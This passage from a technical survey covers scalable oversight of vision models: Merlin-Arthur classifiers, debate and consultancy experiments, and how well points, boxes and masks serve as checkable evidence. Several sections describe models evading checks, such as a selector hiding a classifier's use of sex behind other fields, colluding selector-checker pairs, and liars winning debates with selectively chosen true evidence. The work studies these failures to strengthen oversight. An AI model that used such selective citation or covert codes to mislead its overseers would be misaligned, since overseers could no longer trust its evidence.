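Misleading citations can also arise from training, without any intent to deceive. Suppose developers train two models together. A selector sees the whole image and picks part of it, and a checker sees only that part and names the image's class. Both earn a reward when the checker is right.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the danger with photographs of boats and islands, where sea and sky are equally common in both classes. The selector can learn to show sea if the photograph contains a boat and sky if it contains an island. Once the checker has learned this code, it classifies every photograph correctly from the selector's choice of what to show, although a patch of sea or sky is not itself evidence for either class.

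This is why their Merlin-Arthur classifier has an adversarial selector, Morgana, as well as the honest Merlin, and why Arthur, the checker, doesn't know which of them chose a part. Morgana can exploit the code by showing sky from a photograph of a boat, which leads Arthur to answer "island". Training penalises this mistake, so Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to show the boat or the island itself.

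Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records by training a classifier to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one field from each record and was penalized for showing the field "sex". When Arthur did not have to resist Morgana, Merlin learned to show education for men and weekly working hours for women. An auditor reading these citations would have seen nothing about sex, although the classifier was selecting by it. When the researchers required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed "sex" instead. With a higher penalty, Merlin avoided the field again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

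Marital status and relationship, two fields that correlate strongly with sex, were first removed from the data. Merlin could otherwise have used them to convey a person's sex. An adversary can therefore stop Merlin from using arbitrary codes, but not from using real correlations in the data.

### A bound on how informative the selected parts are

Wäldchen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the precision of Merlin's selections, averaged over all images. The precision of a selected part is the share of images containing that part that belong to the same class as the original image. With two classes of equal size, a precision of 1 means that the part determines the class, and 0.5 means that it gives no information about the class. Selective citation relies on parts with low precision, such as the stretch of barrier, which could appear on a site with a fully fenced shaft or a half-fenced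 one.

The bound is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s / (α B))

where

- ε_c is the completeness error, the share of images that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's parts;
- ε_s is the soundness error, the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class;
- B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller;
- α is Morgana's success rate at finding parts that convince Arthur, relative to Merlin's, on images that contain such parts;
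- κ is the asymmetric feature correlation, which measures how much more a set of parts is bunched together in one class than in the other.

Both error rates use the worse of the two classes.

Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with a made-up set of 14 images. The first class has six images with a different single fish in each, and one image with six different fruits. The second class has six images with one of these fruits each, and one image with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Arthur is right on 12 of the 14 images, and even a perfect Morgana can mislead him only on the other two. But each fish and each fruit appears in one image of each class, so any one of them has a precision of only 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Among images that contain fish, one from the second class contains a particular fish with a probability of 1, and one from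 the first class with a probability of 1/6. The ratio of these probabilities gives κ = 6. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, Arthur would be right 99% of the time, although each fish or fruit would still have a precision of only 0.5.

Suppose the completeness error is 0.05, the soundness error is 0.01, the classes are of equal size and the selectors are equally strong. If κ = 2, the last term of the bound is 0.02 / (0.95 + 0.02) ≈ 0.02, so the precision is at least 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. If κ = 20, the term rises to 0.2 / (0.95 + 0.2) ≈ 0.17, and the guaranteed precision drops to 0.78.

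| Correlation κ | Relative strength α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.49 |

The error rates are the same in every row, and anyone with a labelled test set can measure them. But *Neural Concept Verifier* acknowledges that nobody can in general estimate κ and α from data. It uses the bound to motivate its method but does not measure it. Precision is also hard to measure, because the same part has to recur in several images, and a crop from a photograph hardly ever recurs exactly.

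One way to limit κ is to restrict what the model may cite. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ cannot exceed the number of different parts that can be selected from an image. If the model must cite exactly one of 20 fixed tiles, κ is at most 20, and the error rates above guarantee a precision of 0.78 if the selectors are equally strong. If it may cite any two tiles, there are 190 combinations and the guarantee falls to 0.28, which is too low to be useful. Masks give an even weaker guarantee, because the number of possible masks doubles with every pixel.

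In tests with pairs of handwritten digits, assuming that κ and α had no large effect, the bound always stayed below the measured precision. It came close when Merlin could show many pixels but dropped sharply when Merlin could show only a few. An overseer who wants small crops for privacy would therefore get a weaker guarantee.

A high κ might do little harm if misleading parts were hard to find. In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, Wäldchen (2023) studies a Merlin and an Arthur who collude to use uninformative parts while keeping both error rates low. They need parts that are spread thinly over one class and concentrated in a few images of the other. Finding such parts is closely related to finding a densely connected group in a large network. Wäldchen proves that finding the most deceptive selection is NP-hard. If a further conjecture about dense networks holds, no efficient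 algorithm can guarantee a selection within a factor much smaller than m^(1/8) of the most deceptive one, where m is the number of possible parts.

For a million parts, m^(1/8) is about 5.6, so the result still allows algorithms that come fairly close to the worst deception. It also concerns the hardest cases, and typical ones may be easy. Wäldchen notes that classification is NP-hard in the worst case, yet machine learning solves real instances of it. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect such collusion to be difficult, but does not rule it out.

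### Wider crops, opponents and required context

**Wider crops** would expose the gap in the barrier. In *Selected Facts*, Antic and Chakraborty (2022) analyse the general version of this remedy, in which a sender must reveal a minimum number of true facts but chooses which ones. Their results can be applied to a site with three items, each equally likely to be in order or not, which the overseer wants to approve if at least two are in order. This application assumes that the overseer follows a recommendation that is at least as likely to be right as wrong, and that the model can commit to a reporting policy in advance.

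There are four acceptable and four unacceptable combinations. To get an unacceptable one approved, the model pairs it with an acceptable one that matches it on the facts the model reveals, and reports only that the site is one of the two. If the model has to reveal one fact, it can pair off all four unacceptable combinations and get every site approved. If it has to reveal two, it can still get three of the four approved, but not the site with nothing in order. The deception is completely prevented only if the model has to reveal all three facts.

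More evidence of the same kind may not help. Antic and Chakraborty recall that after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, studies ordered by General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, found negligible fallout at ground zero. American officials used this finding to deny reports of lingering illness. Gamma radiation probably caused the illness, but detecting the radiation would have taken more elaborate tests.

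An opponent that sees the whole image can point to the gap in the barrier, and the overseer needs only one more crop to check this. But the opponent has to be strong enough. As the table shows, a Morgana with a tenth of Merlin's success rate weakens the guarantee as much as a tenfold increase in κ. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that auditors could test a company's classifier with their own Morgana, which works only if the auditors' Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin. In the example with the fish and fruits, even a perfect Morgana leaves the precision at 0.5. An opponent that replies about a particular image can also cite selectively. If a model correctly answered "speeding" in the road-sign case, an opponent could use the genuine "SLOW DOWN!" crop to argue against that answer.

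**Required context** gives the model less choice. The tool could release each tile only with its neighbours, or the overseer could require every claim about a shaft to come with a crop of its whole rim. If each of the 20 tiles comes with a fixed set of neighbours, there are still only 20 possible citations, so the limit on κ does not rise, as it does when the model may combine tiles freely.

Fixing the order of evidence can also help. Antic and Chakraborty describe a result by Fishman and Hagerty (1989) about a sender who has several signals, each favourable or unfavourable, and may reveal only one. The receiver can put the signals in an arbitrary order and, if the sender reveals the fourth, conclude that the first three were unfavourable. An overseer could likewise number the views of a scaffold and require the model to cite the first that supports its claim.

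Required context also addresses the problem Dye identified, because a model whose view was blocked can now prove it by submitting the blocked frame. If it submits nothing, the overseer can assume the worst, and the unravelling argument applies again. But the overseer must write the requirement before the model makes its claim, so the requirement can miss hazards the overseer did not anticipate. For example, a rule that every crop of a shaft must show the whole rim will not reveal a frayed rope on the scaffold above.

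## Experiments in which the judge never sees the image

The theory does not settle how often a real judge finds the right answer when it sees only what interested parties reveal. In some of the experiments below, the judge received pieces of the input that nobody could fake, while in others it received only statements about the input.

### Handwritten digits, one pixel at a time

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They first trained the judge, a small neural network, to name the digit from a few pixels chosen at random from its strokes. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

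Two debaters then saw the whole image, but the judge did not. One debater argued honestly for the true digit, and the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, the smallest possible crops, until the judge had six, or four in the shorter game. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not change a pixel's value.

Both debaters were search programs rather than trained models. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations before each move, and ran 10,000 trials per move. They scored the outcomes with the judge itself, so they could compute its response to any set of pixels. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because training it together with the debaters would require knowing the true answers, which debate is supposed to supply.

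In the version of the game with commitment, the liar named a false digit before the first move and won only if the judge scored that digit above the true one. In the version without commitment, the liar won if the judge scored any wrong digit highest. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels | First to move | Judge with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
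|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment matters because the honest debater then knows which wrong digit to refute and can use every pixel to show where the true digit differs from it. If the liar does not have to commit, the same few pixels must favour the true digit over all nine others, because the liar can switch to whichever one fits them best.

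The liar could still choose which lie to tell, so Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and gave the liar the win if any of the nine lies succeeded. The honest debater therefore had to win all nine games, but could use different pixels in each. Playing nine games also gave the liar nine chances to benefit from a poor search by its opponent, so the researchers averaged three searches for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater's win rate was slightly lower, at 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

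Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving last. Without it, the honest debater won 14 to 17 percentage points more often when the liar moved first, but with it the difference was about 3 points. An overseer can easily adopt the same rule by requiring a model to state its exact claim before choosing its pointers, and then holding it to that claim.

Even with commitment and six pixels, the liar won on one image in nine using only true pixels. These successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. The judge's errors on random pixels were more scattered.

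Irving and colleagues attribute the clustering to the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, those on a stroke. The strokes of a 5 lie roughly where an 8 also has strokes, so most of what the honest debater could show was consistent with both digits. A 5 differs from an 8 in having a gap on the left side, which the rule prevented debaters from revealing. A pointer format that can only mark objects has the same problem, because a model cannot use it to show that a guardrail is missing.

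### How much the opponent contributes

Random pixels are a weak baseline, since a model trying to convince a judge will choose its evidence. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* therefore repeats the experiment with a second baseline called consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent. The paper divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. The images come from three collections, one of digits, one of clothing, and one of animals and vehicles. Each collection also has a version altered to remove simple statistical cues.

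A judge can classify an image accurately from only four cells if they are well chosen. With random cells, the judge named 60.6% of the digits correctly. This rose to 99.2% when a selector picked the cells that best supported the answer of a second classifier, which saw the whole image. On photographs of animals and vehicles, the same kind of selection raised the judge's accuracy from 39.3% to 70.2%, almost as high as the 70.9% of the classifier that saw the whole image.

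The consultant, however, is rewarded for convincing the judge, so it names whichever class it can make look most likely. When the judge had learned only from random cells, a consultant that searched harder for convincing evidence named the true class less often, with accuracy falling by 3.1% to 22.8% across the six sets of images. Debate did not show this decline, and at full search strength it was 4.8% to 22.9% more accurate than consultancy. But its advantage over a consultant with no skill at selecting cells never exceeded 2.9%. The opposing debater mainly kept the judge from being fooled and added little information.

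The results changed when the judge could learn how the other side chose its evidence. After training on evidence selected by a consultant, the judge named 95.8% of digits correctly. After training on debates in which the opponent only criticised, it reached 92.3% if each side revealed two cells in one turn, and 85.2% if they took turns revealing one cell at a time. Knowing which debater had revealed each cell helped the judge, as hiding this lowered the two debate figures to 87.0% and 73.7%.

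This training used the true label of every image. An overseer has such labels only for practice material, and the judge's skill may not carry over to unlabelled inputs. High accuracy also does not show that the cells would convince a person, because a selector and a judge that adapt to each other can settle on a code that only they share. Merlin-Arthur classifiers include an adversarial selector because of this danger. In a variant where the judge could also read the class the agent claimed, the best policy the judge learned was mostly to believe the claim.

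### The cat-or-dog game

Irving and colleagues also built a website for a similar game between people. Two debaters see a photograph of either a cat or a dog, and a judge must decide which animal it shows. The debaters argue in ordinary language and can draw rectangles on the photograph, but the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game. Irving and colleagues recommend assigning sides at random, so that one debater has to lie.

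In their example, the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar cannot admit this, so he replies that the animal is a dog on a lawn and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that if the green were grass, the top or bottom of a thin rectangle drawn there would also be green. Each reply commits the liar to more claims about particular places in the image, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals.

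The rectangle makes the claim specific enough for an opponent to contradict and gives the judge a fixed place to ask about. It contains no picture, so it proves nothing to the judge on its own. The limit of one pixel is also less strict than it looks, because most claims about colours never need a lookup as long as one remains possible. If one debater misstates a pixel's colour and the other knows it, the other can win by revealing the pixel, and in effect concedes the point by not revealing it.

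Irving and colleagues played the game only informally. They found that lying successfully was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play, and that the honest player usually won. They did not report win rates or the number of games, and left formal tests to future work. The game therefore illustrates how coordinates could help a blind judge, but these informal results do not measure how much they help.

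### Verified quotations in debates about text

Text debates provide measurements that the cat-or-dog game lacks. A quotation that a program has matched to the source works much like a revealed pixel, because a debater can choose which one to show but can't make one up.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Many of the debaters came from a university debate team. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations, which the judge saw highlighted. In consultancy, a single person had twice the space and argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

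Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates revealed 3.5% of a story on average, and consultancies revealed 5.8%. Judges therefore saw more genuine evidence in consultancies but made worse decisions, because a single party had selected that evidence. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. These last two percentages are each based on only about 25 mistakes, but they indicate that selective citation misleads people even when every quotation is real.

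An opponent helped judges only if it was competent. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4 supplied less evidence than the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of story, with people or language models as judges.

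| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Another experiment used GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge to separate the effect of quotations from that of arguments. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, least accurate with arguments alone, and in between with both. Arguments without quotations made it easier to lie, and adding arguments to quotations helped the debater who defended the wrong answer. Among the experiments discussed here, this is the most direct evidence that a checkable pointer can help a blind judge more than an explanation can.

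Quotations have limits that image pointers are likely to share. Khan and colleagues examined the human judges' mistakes in debates and found that 67% involved the honest side choosing poor quotations, and 26% involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate by quoting. Some model judges also gave weight to quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. An interface could prevent this by withholding any pointer that fails the lookup.

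Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to three text tasks in which the judge lacked the source. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four judges, ranging from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering without the source. Gemma 7B did no better with a debate than by answering alone. All four judges, even Gemma 7B, were most accurate when they read the article themselves instead of relying on evidence selected for them.

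In another, more realistic form of consultancy, the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. On the text tasks, that answer was correct 88% of the time. The judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

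### When the judge has the image

Kenton and colleagues also report a multimodal task in which the judge and debaters all saw each image, so it does not test a blind judge. It used 128 questions from MMMU, a collection of college-level questions that combine text and images, and nobody supplied pointers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model in the study that could process images, so it served as both debater and judge, which meant that the judge and debaters did not differ in ability either.

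Consultancy did significantly worse than the alternatives on this task. The difference between debate and letting the judge answer directly was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The judge had both the image and the debaters' skill, so the result is weak evidence about how an overseer without either would perform.

A judge with access to an image may not use it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that vision-language models comparing two answers to a question about an image performed only slightly worse when the image was removed. The models tended to prefer the more informative answer. In one example, a judge chose an answer that named a park, although when asked separately it recognised that the image gave no clue to the name.

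A blind judge's high score does not by itself show that the arguments conveyed what was in the image, because the wording of the question and answers may already reveal much of the answer. Khan and colleagues controlled for this by measuring the judge's score without any help, which gave the 48% and 60% in the table above.

### Two sighted models before a text-only judge

Adhikari and Lapata ran the experiment closest to the case of an overseer who cannot see the input. Their debaters were four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The judge was a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, trained to reason step by step. The questions came from MMMU, MME (yes-or-no questions about images) and MathVista (mathematical problems with figures).

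Each pair of models debated only the questions they disagreed on, and each model defended its own answer. After two rounds, the judge read the transcript and a general description of the image from each debater. On multiple-choice questions, it could also reject both answers. In consultancy, one model defended its answer while the judge asked questions.

| Model | Its own accuracy on disputed questions | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Judge's accuracy after debate |
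|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

The only baseline is the first column, which measures the debaters rather than the judge. A judge that picked a debater at random would be right about 42% of the time, if all pairings count equally. Always siding with Qwen2.5-VL, the best model, would give 55.0% on the questions it disputed, and the debates improved on that by 5.5 percentage points. For that model, adding an opponent to consultancy made almost no difference. When one debater was much stronger than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME, debate and consultancy both made the answers worse.

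Adhikari and Lapata did not measure how well the judge would do with only the question and the possible answers. This is a serious gap because of the judge's size and training. Many MMMU questions require college-level knowledge, and a strong reasoner could correct a debater's chemistry without learning anything about the picture. Some of the gain may therefore come from the judge's own knowledge rather than from its supervision of what the debaters saw.

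The debaters were instructed to mention the position, colour and size of relevant objects, and the Molmo models can output points, but the judge received no pointer that it could check. It scored each statement from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility, where credibility depended largely on detail. It kept the statements with full marks and compared them with the same debater's description of the image. This can expose contradictions, but a detailed and consistent invention would pass. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description could mislead the judge.

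In one of their transcripts, the two Molmo models disagreed about a map that used darker shades for states with more hospital beds per person. In the first round, one wrote that Georgia was darker than New Jersey, and the other wrote the reverse. In the second round, both switched. The judge could choose among these four statements only by their wording. A point on each state and a program that reads pixel values would have been enough to settle which was darker.

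Adhikari and Lapata trained two models on the reasoning in the judge's verdicts, testing each on a collection left out of its training. The older model, LLaVA-1.5, improved from an average of 45.3% to 52.1% after training on debates, but fell to 43.4% after training on consultancies. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2% to 67.5% with debates and to 65.0% with consultancies. Arguments alone can therefore be accurate enough to train on, at least when two models have already disagreed. If both models make the same mistake about an image, the question never reaches the judge.

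No published experiment appears to have repeated such debates with a text-only judge that can ask a trusted checker to describe crops or use a tool to look up coordinates. The judge in the 36-cell experiment receives real pieces of the image, but it is an image classifier that reads no arguments. It is therefore still unknown whether pointers would help a judge that cannot see the image as much as quotations helped judges of text. Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the image, or tying the debaters' arguments more closely to visual evidence.

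## Comparing points, boxes, masks and crops as evidence

A point on each state would have settled the Molmo models' dispute about hospital beds, but the other kinds of pointer would each have had a drawback. A box around New Jersey would also have contained parts of other states, which could have distorted the average colour. A mask would have given the right average, but somebody would have had to trace the state's border. A crop from the middle of a state would have shown the state's shade but not which state it was.

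### What each format commits the model to

**A point** is two numbers, and it shows only that the object covers that spot. A tool can cut a window of fixed size around the point or pass it to a segmentation program that outlines whatever lies there, a use that *PointRL* also mentions. A person without the image can use points to work out order and rough distance, such as which of two workers stands further left. But a point doesn't show the object's extent, so one on a worker's chest could refer to a strap, the harness, the vest or the worker, and the right window size is uncertain.

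**A box** is four numbers and also commits the model to the object's size. A tool, or a person without the image, can therefore check the model's claims against each other. For example, a helmet's box should not be larger than its wearer's. However, boxes include background, and a box around a ladder that leans across the frame contains mostly other things. Models also tend to box too much when asked for part of an object. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that returns a whole mug when asked for its handle.

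**A mask** commits the model to a yes or no for every pixel, about 2.1 million of them in a 1920 by 1080 frame. A tool can use it to measure the object's area, shape and average colour, but a person without the image can do little with the mask itself. Masks also take a lot of work to produce and judge. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, note that vision-language models do not return masks when prompted directly, and that their boxes are often noisy. They therefore used SAM3, a program that outlines objects matching a short phrase. A second model accepted or rejected each candidate after looking at the original image, the image with the mask drawn on it, and an enlarged crop. A mask made this way depends partly on the segmentation program, so an error in the outline may not come from the model that pointed to the object.

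A crop is the only one of the four that a sighted person without the file can judge directly. A detector or a second model can also check it. Without coordinates, a crop is evidence only that this picture appears somewhere in the input. It doesn't show where the object was or what lay outside the crop's edges.

### Four pointers to one harness

Suppose the building-site model claims that the worker on the scaffold is wearing a harness. The table shows which errors a checker could find, depending on whether the tool displays a small window around a point, the contents of a box, only the pixels inside a mask, or a tight crop without coordinates.

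| Error | Point | Box | Mask | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker wears a plain vest | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| The harness hangs on a rail behind the worker | Visible only in a wider window | Visible if the tool adds a margin | Hidden | Visible only in a wider crop |
| The harness is on a worker on the ground | Position gives it away | Position gives it away | Position gives it away | Hidden |
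| The model cites one harness as two | Hidden if the points are well apart | Overlap gives it away | Overlap gives it away | Easy to miss |
| The model marks the whole worker as the harness | Hidden | Size gives it away | Shape gives it away | Visible |

The position test also needs a trusted pointer to the scaffold. Even then, a worker standing in front of the scaffold can appear to be on it, so the checker may still need a wide crop.

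Duplicate points can inflate a count. *PinGround* (2026) describes a model that wrote 143 points per image for an average of 44 objects, because it often repeated earlier points. A tool can remove exact repeats, but it cannot tell from two nearby points alone whether they mark one worker or two. Boxes make this easier, since two boxes that almost coincide probably mark the same object.

No format is best on every row, but a box with a margin exposes the most errors for how little the model has to write, which is four numbers. The model can add a point with little extra output to show which object in the box it means.

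### How accurately current models point

In *GroundingPI*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared their own 4-billion-parameter model, trained specifically to locate things, with 44 others. The scores below are percentages that fall when a model misses objects or marks things that are not there. GPT-6 Astra is a general model from OpenAI, SenseNova-Vision is a smaller vision-language model, and Grounding DINO is an older detector that accepts free-form descriptions.

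| Model | Boxes: everyday photographs | Boxes: dense scenes | Boxes: tiny objects | Points: everyday photographs | Points: dense scenes | Points: tiny objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.8 | 65.0 | 37.1 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 65.6 |
| GroundingPI | 63.0 | 74.5 | 40.4 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 67.5 |
| SenseNova-Vision | 57.5 | 68.1 | 42.4 | 73.0 | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 60.6 | 24.9 | 34.5 | 70.4 | 32.9 | 39.5 |

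Points score higher partly because the test is easier. A point counts if it lands anywhere on the object, whereas the box score combines results at IoU thresholds from 0.50 (lenient) to 0.95 (strict). When the description refers to particular people in a photograph, GPT-6 Astra scores about the same with boxes (83.0) and points (83.8). The claim about the worker on the scaffold is closer to this case than to a search for every tiny object in a scene.

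Small objects do badly on the box score for a geometric reason. If a box has the right size but sits a distance δ too far to one side of an object of width w, then

IoU = (w − δ) / (w + δ)

so the box passes a threshold τ only if δ is at most w(1 − τ)/(1 + τ). For a harness 100 pixels wide, this allows an error of 33 pixels at the 0.50 threshold and 2.6 pixels at 0.95. For a distant harness 12 pixels wide, it allows 4 pixels and 0.3 pixels. Many models write coordinates in thousandths of the image's width, which are 1.9 pixels apart in a frame 1920 pixels wide, so rounding alone can make the small box fail the strict test. This matters less to a checker than to a benchmark, because a tool that adds a margin of a few pixels will still show the whole harness.

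Specialised systems are still better in some settings. In dense scenes, GroundingPI's boxes score more than 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, although GPT-6 Astra is better at pointing. On page layouts, DocLayout-YOLO, a detector with a fixed list of page elements, scores 81.1 and GPT-6 Astra 77.5. On scanned receipts, GroundingPI scores 72.5, the text-reading system PaddleOCRv5 58.6 and GPT-6 Astra 53.6. But on screenshots of professional software, GPT-6 Astra finds the right element 93.2% of the time and GroundingPI only 65.8%. Grounding DINO's results in dense scenes also show that specialised systems aren't always better. An overseer using a detector to check a model's boxes should first confirm that the detector is better at that kind of image.

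Mehrab and colleagues compared several ways of producing masks for whole objects and for parts such as a cat's tail. They scored each by its average IoU with the true region.

| Route to the mask | Parts | Whole objects |
|---|---|---|
| A point from Molmo, outlined by SAM3 | 8.9 | 57.6 |
| A box from Grounding DINO, outlined by SAM3 | 13.1 | 79.3 |
| A phrase given directly to SAM3 | 33.1 | 85.3 |
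| Boxes and points from their own trained model, outlined by SAM2 | 38.6 | 87.5 |

The first two rows differ in the model as well as the format, so they do not prove that boxes make better prompts than points. When Mehrab and colleagues replaced the outlining program SAM2 with SAM3 in the last row, no score changed by more than 0.7 points. The quality of a mask therefore depends mainly on how well the point or box locates the object. Even the best method's masks overlap poorly with most parts, so an overseer can get a usable mask of a worker but not yet a dependable mask of a part such as a buckle.

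### Text, documents and coordinate systems

Text requires more precision than most objects because lines and words lie close together. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,500 screenshots, including spreadsheets and long documents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 pointed to the right word 90.2% of the time, but drew an acceptable box around a stretch of text or a form field only 56.0% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.8% and 30.6%. An acceptable box had to cover at least 90% of the target, and at least 70% of the box had to lie on the target. The pointing and box tasks used different targets, so the gap does not come from the format alone.

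Two other models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, failed for a simpler reason. The instructions asked for positions in pixels on a 1024 by 768 screen, but both models mostly returned numbers on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their scores were 3.1% and 2.8%, and rose to 78.1% and 55.4% when Sacco and colleagues converted the numbers.

If a tool misreads the model's coordinate system, an overseer who cannot see the image could easily mistake the error for a false claim. Suppose a harness is centred on pixel (1500, 400) in a frame of 1920 by 1080. On a scale of 0 to 1000 along each axis, its position is (781, 370). A tool that reads these numbers as pixels crops the image more than 700 pixels too far to the left, and the checker correctly reports that the crop shows no harness. Checking that the coordinates fall inside the frame will not catch the mistake, because both pairs are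 valid pixel positions. The model should state its coordinate system with every pointer, and the overseer should test that system on an image with known targets.

In *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around a given word, phrase, line or paragraph on a page. They counted a box as correct if its IoU with the correct box was at least 0.5. GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 32.0%. The best general model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, reached 54.5%. PreciseDoc, which Lu and colleagues trained for the task, reached 81.8%.

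In another test, the models had to answer questions about documents and box their evidence. GPT-5.2 answered 91.9% of the questions correctly, but its boxes had an average overlap score of only 2.2% with the true evidence. Gemini 3 Flash answered only 79.9% correctly, but its boxes scored 60.2%. Gemini 3 Flash would be more useful to an overseer who can see only what is inside the boxes, because most of GPT-5.2's boxes would contain nothing relevant. Some of GPT-5.2's failures may come from a mismatch of coordinate systems. GPT-6 Astra's score on page layouts suggests that later models are much better at drawing boxes on documents, although that test did not require finding evidence for an answer.

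### Boxes and points as training rewards

Zhang and colleagues compared the formats by training Gemma3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, to include either boxes or points in its reasoning. The training examples had the same images, questions and reasoning, and differed only in whether they used boxes or points. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and, in some versions, accurate boxes or points. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over two sets of counting questions and four sets of questions about spatial relations.

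| Version | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| Boxes, no reward for their accuracy | 24.0% | 49.2% |
| Boxes, with a reward for their accuracy | 25.0% | 51.1% |
| Points, no reward for their accuracy | 25.7% | 50.4% |
| Points, with a reward for their accuracy | 25.5% | 50.4% |

Points did slightly better at counting, where the model has to tell objects apart but does not need their edges. The formats were about equal on spatial questions. The accuracy reward improved results on all six sets of questions when the model used boxes, but made no consistent difference when it used points.

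Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the box reward is the IoU, which rises gradually as a box approaches its target. The point reward depends on whether each point falls inside the mask of a separate object. It stays the same as a point moves within a mask and can change abruptly when the point crosses the edge, so the model gets less guidance on how to improve.

These differences are only a point or two, and the scores measure answers, not how easy they are to check. A version trained to reason without pointers did much worse than the original model, but its responses got steadily shorter during training, so it is a poor baseline for measuring how much the pointers helped.

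### Why a second look at a box helps less than it seems

In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, could improve a box by looking at it again. The model drew a box around a described object, then twice received the image with its box marked in red and corrected the box. They trained the model first on examples of corrections and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the chosen box had an IoU of at least 0.5 on 505 test cases.

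| Which of the three boxes counts | Trained on corrections | With reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| The last | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| The one at which the box stops moving much | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| The one the model is most confident about | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| The one closest to the true box | 82.0% | 82.0% |

A real system could not use the method in the last row, because choosing the closest box requires knowing the true one. That method scores 2.4 points above the 79.6% that the original model achieves with a single box, but every rule that a real system could follow did worse than keeping the first box. Without the extra training, accuracy after two corrections fell to 17.0%.

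The model's confidence that a box was right correlated only weakly with the box's IoU (about 0.22). When Tripathy and Krishnan drew the true box on the image instead of the model's own, the average IoU of the next answer rose by just 0.01.

Mehrab and colleagues found something similar with a related model. Training it to criticise its own boxes slightly improved its masks of parts, but it kept nearly all of this gain when it skipped the self-criticism at test time (75.4 without it, 75.6 with it). Both studies used small models from one family, and larger ones may judge their own boxes better. Until there is evidence that they do, an overseer should not rely on a model's claim that it has rechecked a box, and should send the crop to a separate checker.

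### Proving where a crop came from

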